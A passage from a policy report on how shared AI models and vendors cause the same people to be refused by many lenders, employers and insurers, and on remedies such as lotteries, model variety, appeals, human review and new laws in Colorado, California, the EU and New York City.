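The draws must be independent across lenders. If all ten use a vendor that makes one draw per applicant, the applicant still has an 80% chance of being refused everywhere. With two vendors that each make one draw, the chance is 64%. Lenders shouldn't ask their AI agents to pick a random answer, since Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model often make the same supposedly unusual choice. An ordinary random-number generator would avoid this problem. Each lender could keep its own result for several months so that nobody can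 reapply every day until they succeed, but it should not share the result with other lenders.

The lottery costs lenders more the further applicants are below the cutoff. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a 10% risk of default. A loan to someone with a 12% risk loses $200 on average, so accepting one in five such applicants costs the lender an average of $40 per applicant. If the applicant stops after the first approval, the ten lenders together lose about $179 on average, and the applicant has an 89% chance of getting a loan. A loan to someone with a 30% risk would lose $2,000 on average, which is why the lottery covers only people near the cutoff.

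A lender with a fixed amount to lend could free up money by also refusing, at random, one in five applicants just above the cutoff. An applicant in that group who applied to all ten lenders would have about a one in ten million chance of being refused by all of them.

The lottery has a smaller effect on the whole population, because most people who are refused everywhere are too far below the cutoff to enter it. Jain, Creel and Wilson simulated several decision-makers that could each accept a quarter of applicants. In one case, a lottery for half the places reduced the expected success rate of the people chosen by about 2%. With three or more decision-makers, it lowered the systemic exclusion rate by over 20%.

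They also tested the idea on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and a lottery for half the places lowered this by only 0.8%.

A lottery can lower accuracy even less if it is held among people about whom models disagree. Jain, Creel and Wilson trained 11 models on different samples of the data. They gave help directly to people whom every model put in the top quarter, and held a lottery among people whom only some models put there. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff lowered it by 0.6 points.

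A hiring lottery changes who gets hired but not how many people. Jain, Creel and Wilson rule out using chance in criminal trials, where each defendant's case should be decided on its own facts. Using chance would be dangerous for requests that every model should refuse, since one answer can be enough to do harm.

### Use outside simulations

Lotteries have been used the longest. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite lotteries for places at public schools and medical schools, and for COVID-19 treatments. These examples show that institutions can run lotteries for important opportunities, but not how much independent lotteries at many firms would reduce exclusion. According to Hedden and Raghavan, LinkedIn and Netflix also take chances, sometimes showing people or films with lower estimated quality to learn more about them.

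Some firms already use different models, with mixed results. Pymetrics trained its models separately for each employer, yet people were still rejected by every employer they applied to more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The US lending platform that added education and employment data did better, mainly because it used different information. Switching to a new supplier does not necessarily provide that.

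The other two remedies have been tested less. Cohen and colleagues give proofs but no trials, and Hedden and Raghavan tested their market-wide ensemble only in simulations.

### Who would choose to be different

A firm normally wants the most accurate model it can afford, even if its competitors use the same one. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, both firms chose the shared algorithm although they would have done better if neither had used it. Lotteries create a similar problem, because the lender pays the $40 and the applicant gets most of the benefit.

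Competition sometimes gives firms a reason to differ. In a simple example from Raghavan's study of generative AI, two producers each choose between a product worth 3 and one worth 2. If they choose the same product, they split its value. Without competition, both would always make the more valuable product, but with competition, each does best by making the less valuable one 20% of the time. Total value would be highest if each made it 40% of the time, so competition produces some variety but less than would be ideal.

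A less accurate model can also become the better choice as competition increases. In Raghavan's word game, players lose points when others give the same answer. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%, so a player with no competitors would choose Llama. When there were more players, most of them did better with Phi-3.5, which could produce a wider range of valid answers.

These results apply when a firm loses something by making the same choice as its competitors. Lenders lose something when they all approve the same borrower, because only one may get the business, so each has a reason to look for good borrowers the others have missed. But a lender that refuses someone is no worse off if the others refuse that person too. The incentive to choose differently is weaker still in compliance, where a bank that accepts a customer every other bank has refused may gain little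 and risk a large penalty.

Governments could require more variety. Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman suggested making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would prevent the extreme case of a single shared model, but it might achieve little else if different suppliers' models made the same mistakes.

US discrimination law already gives some firms a reason to consider other models. As Jain, Wang and colleagues explain, a firm can be liable for using a model with discriminatory effects if another would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. Some courts have expected firms to make a reasonable search for such an alternative. This could lead firms to avoid a biased model that many of them share, but it would not help someone whom every model misjudges for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected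 characteristic.

A large vendor may be able to add variety more cheaply than its clients can. It could give them different models of similar accuracy, or make a separate random draw for each client. A regulator could then run the same test applications through every client's system and count those that all the systems refuse, which would be more informative than counting suppliers.

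## Appeals, human review and duties to serve

Firms will sometimes all refuse the same person by mistake, even when their models vary widely. Most legal protection starts after the refusal, when people can ask for the reasons, correct their records or have a human review the decision. Lawmakers wrote many of these rights for scores and screening software, but the rights generally also cover decisions made by AI agents. Nearly all of them deal with one firm's decision at a time.

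### What an appeal has to change

An appeal can correct a mistake only if it brings new information or a different judge. Suppose ten lenders share a model that wrongly refuses 100 applicants. If an appeal just runs the same model on the same files, it will refuse all 100 again. An independent human reviewer who reverses half of the wrong refusals would get 50 of the applicants a loan. Appeals to the other lenders would help the remaining 50 only if those lenders' reviewers catch cases the first reviewer missed.

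| What happens after the refusals | Good applicants still without a loan, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The same model rereads the same files | 100 |
| Everyone appeals to one independent reviewer | 50 |
| Everyone appeals to ten reviewers who make independent mistakes | 0.1 |
| Everyone appeals to ten reviewers who all miss the same half | 50 |
| Only 12 people appeal, each to one independent reviewer | 94 |

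Separate appeals are a poor way to correct a mistake shared by ten lenders, even when the reviewers are independent. An applicant who appeals to all ten can expect to win five times, which leaves five wrong refusals in place. The next applicant with the same unusual work history has to go through the same appeals.

Suppose instead that the first successful appeal reveals the cause, for instance that the model treats years spent caring for a parent as unemployment. If the vendor corrects the model, all ten lenders' decisions will change, including those about people who never appealed. A bad correction would also affect all ten, so the vendor has to test each correction first. Amazon's system, described earlier, made as many new shared errors on one dataset as it corrected.

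Human review adds an independent judgment only if the reviewer forms their own view. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI's recommendations may end up rubber-stamping them. Suppose a reviewer would reverse 50% of wrong refusals if they examined every case. If they examined only one case in five and confirmed the rest, they would reverse 10%.

Reviewers also make mistakes in the applicant's favour. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, of whom 100 would repay and 900 would default. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones approves 50 good loans and 45 bad ones. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000, the lender loses $355,000. A lender therefore has a reason to keep reviews rare unless its reviewers are very accurate or most of the people who appeal were wrongly refused.

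### Correcting a credit file

US credit law lets applicants correct the credit files that lenders rely on, but only errors of fact. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either give the main reasons or explain how to request them. If the lender relied on a credit file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the file. The applicant can dispute an entry for free, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate and remove anything it finds wrong or cannot verify. A company that discovers it reported false information must also tell the other nationwide bureaus it reported to, so one dispute can change what every lender sees.

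Correcting an applicant's file does not reopen past refusals, so the applicant has to apply again. It also does not help someone whose file is accurate but contains little information, or someone whom a model assesses wrongly from accurate facts.

The reasons a lender gives could also be wrong if they come from a language model. Reed and colleagues note that such a model will give a plausible explanation of its decision that may not be the true one. An applicant might then spend months paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

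### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The earlier act never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

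The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers jobs, housing, loans, insurance and several other areas. If an automated tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The firm must also explain how to request the name, version and developer of the tool and the sources of the personal data it used.

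Those details could help an applicant find out whether ten refusals had a common cause. If all ten firms named the same version of the same tool, the applicant would know that applying to other firms that use it might be pointless. But the required details do not include the underlying foundation model, which tools from ten vendors could share.

The person can also ask the firm to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. Much as in the earlier example, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. But the firm only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the lender losing $355,000 might say its reviews were not commercially reasonable.

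The law does not let people demand the correction of an opinion, prediction or score. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date, but could not make the vendor change how its model treats a career break. The law also excludes checks for money laundering, sanctions and fraud, so it would not help someone whose name resembles one on a watchlist.

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that individuals cannot sue and that many likely users of these tools are exempt. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept the January start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the attorney general intends to focus on "egregious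 and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw wanted a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules.

California's rules, which start on the same day, require firms to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Opting out could prevent correlated refusals, because a human decides the application before a model can refuse it. It is also risky, since the applicant doesn't know whether the model would have approved them.

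The California rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. They apply only to firms above certain thresholds for revenue or use of personal data, and only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Employers need not offer the opt-out or appeal for a tool they use solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### Challenging a score in the EU

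European data-protection law can apply directly to a shared score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm can make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

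In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The ruling lets people use Article 22 of the GDPR against the bureau, which might correct one score and spare them separate disputes with many lenders. In a February 2025 case about a customer who had been unable to get a mobile phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that giving them a mathematical formula is not enough.

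The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose AI agent rates applicants for many employers. It would be harder to apply to the company behind the foundation model, which may never learn that its model assessed a particular person. The ruling also matters less if a lender's staff give real weight to other evidence.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a human took part in the decision. This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The EU later amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, and they do not address Article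 86.

It is less clear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the amended *Article 113* also postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Act generally covers systems marketed before the new date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A hiring tool sold in 2026 might therefore remain exempt for years. Even where Article 86 applies, it entitles people to an explanation but not to a new decision.

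### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires checks on hiring software before anyone complains. Employers that use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Many employers seem to ignore New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The agency found it especially hard to spot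 violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants were therefore often unaware that software had screened them, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who do not know this are unlikely to complain.

Employers also have some freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the official guidance appears to let vendors merge data from many employers, which can hide racial disparities in particular jobs.

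Even with full compliance, people whom every employer rejects would go undetected, because the audits compare how often a tool selects different groups. If ten employers each reject 30% of every group, their audit results will be the same whether they reject the same people or different ones.

### How often people appeal and win

The available figures on appeals cover credit files and health insurance, not decisions by AI agents. In a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission described a study of 1,001 people who checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% disputed an error that could affect their score, 21% got at least one change to their report, and 13% saw their score change. Disputes therefore often succeed when there is an error, but most participants had nothing to dispute.

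Far fewer people challenge a refusal when nobody prompts them. The health-policy organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older Americans. In 2023, these insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials. The insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of those they reviewed on appeal, so appeals changed fewer than one in ten of all denials.

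The people who did not appeal probably had weaker cases on average. But if their denials were wrong even half as often as the appealed ones, about 36% of all denials would have been uncorrected mistakes. A vendor that studies only the appeals would miss most of these. It could learn more if reviewers examined a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged.

### Bank accounts and insurance of last resort

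Governments can also guarantee access to a service, so that people do not have to win an appeal to get it. Under a 2014 EU directive, anyone legally resident in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, including people with no fixed address. A bank that offers these accounts has ten business days to open one or refuse. The directive limits the grounds for refusal and the account need not include an overdraft, so a bank cannot refuse someone because of a low credit score or the risk of bad publicity. The US order on fair banking does less for individuals, because it concerns banks' reasons for refusing people and does not guarantee anyone an account.

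A bank must still refuse to open an account if doing so would break money-laundering rules, so an unresolved watchlist match can block even a basic account. The directive covers only consumers, so it would not help a tobacco shop.

Britain adopted the same rules on basic accounts while it was an EU member, and its largest banks had about seven million of these accounts open in 2021. Many of those customers might have got an ordinary account somewhere, so the figure does not show how many people every bank would have refused. Fees for basic accounts must be reasonable, and in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Deutsche Bank's charge of €8.99 a month as too high.

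Insurance of last resort costs more because the people insurers refuse often have expensive claims. Before federal law stopped US health insurers from turning away sick people in 2014, 35 states ran pools for people insurers would not accept. KFF reports that about 226,000 people were enrolled in 2011. Members usually paid one and a half to two times the standard premium, but the pools lost more than $1.2 billion that year, or about $5,500 per member. Most pools also made new members wait months before covering an existing illness.

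California's FAIR Plan insures homes that ordinary insurers consider too exposed to fire, and it can pass its losses on to every property insurer in the state. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it collected $1 billion this way. So even if every insurer refuses a risk, they may still have to pay part of its cost, although they may recover some of the money from their other customers.

Guarantees work best for services that are cheap to provide and not scarce, such as basic accounts. Guaranteeing loans to people likely to default would cost much more, and guaranteeing someone a job at a particular employer would take that job from someone else.

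### Who can see refusals across firms

Reed and colleagues write that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. A lender cannot tell from its own records whether the other nine refused the same person. A vendor with many clients can see more, as pymetrics could, but not what happens to people who apply through its rivals. The company behind the foundation model might see every request but not know what the firms finally decided.

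US companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce demographics to the government each year, but Bommasani and colleagues note that these totals cannot show what happened to one applicant at several firms. Anti-discrimination agencies may also lack authority to investigate if the people rejected everywhere do not share a protected characteristic such as race or age.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. If privacy rules prevent even anonymous linking of applications, agencies could instead track unemployment and the length of job searches in household surveys. This test is much weaker because recessions also lengthen job searches.

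An auditor could count how many employers refused each applicant without learning anyone's identity if the employers replaced each applicant's name with a code that is the same at every firm. The auditor would still need evidence about applicants' suitability, which the pymetrics records lacked.

Agencies could also track how many firms depend on the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's hiring algorithms in May 2023, so an outage there could delay hiring at many employers at once. Colorado's new law will require firms to keep records of their compliance, which may include the version of each tool they used. These records could show which firms shared a tool if the attorney general collected them, but the law does not require firms to file them routinely.

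Legislators could give outside researchers a right to the data. The EU already does this for online platforms with at least 45 million users there, and Bommasani and colleagues ask lawmakers to consider something similar for hiring algorithms. The vendor pymetrics shared data voluntarily, but the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

### When the model company makes the mistake

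Model companies offer some remedies for wrongful blocks, but mainly to their own customers. Anthropic and OpenAI let users appeal account suspensions. Microsoft lets approved business customers loosen the filters on its Azure OpenAI service. A loan applicant whose business plan triggers a filter normally has no account with the model company, and may not know which company it is.

If the lender's system records the block as a refusal, a human review under the Colorado law could correct it, but only for that lender.

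Correcting the filter itself would help applicants at every firm that uses it. The model company can correct it only if it learns of the mistake, and a lender that gets an answer by retrying with another model has little reason to report it. The filter could then keep blocking the same people at other lenders.
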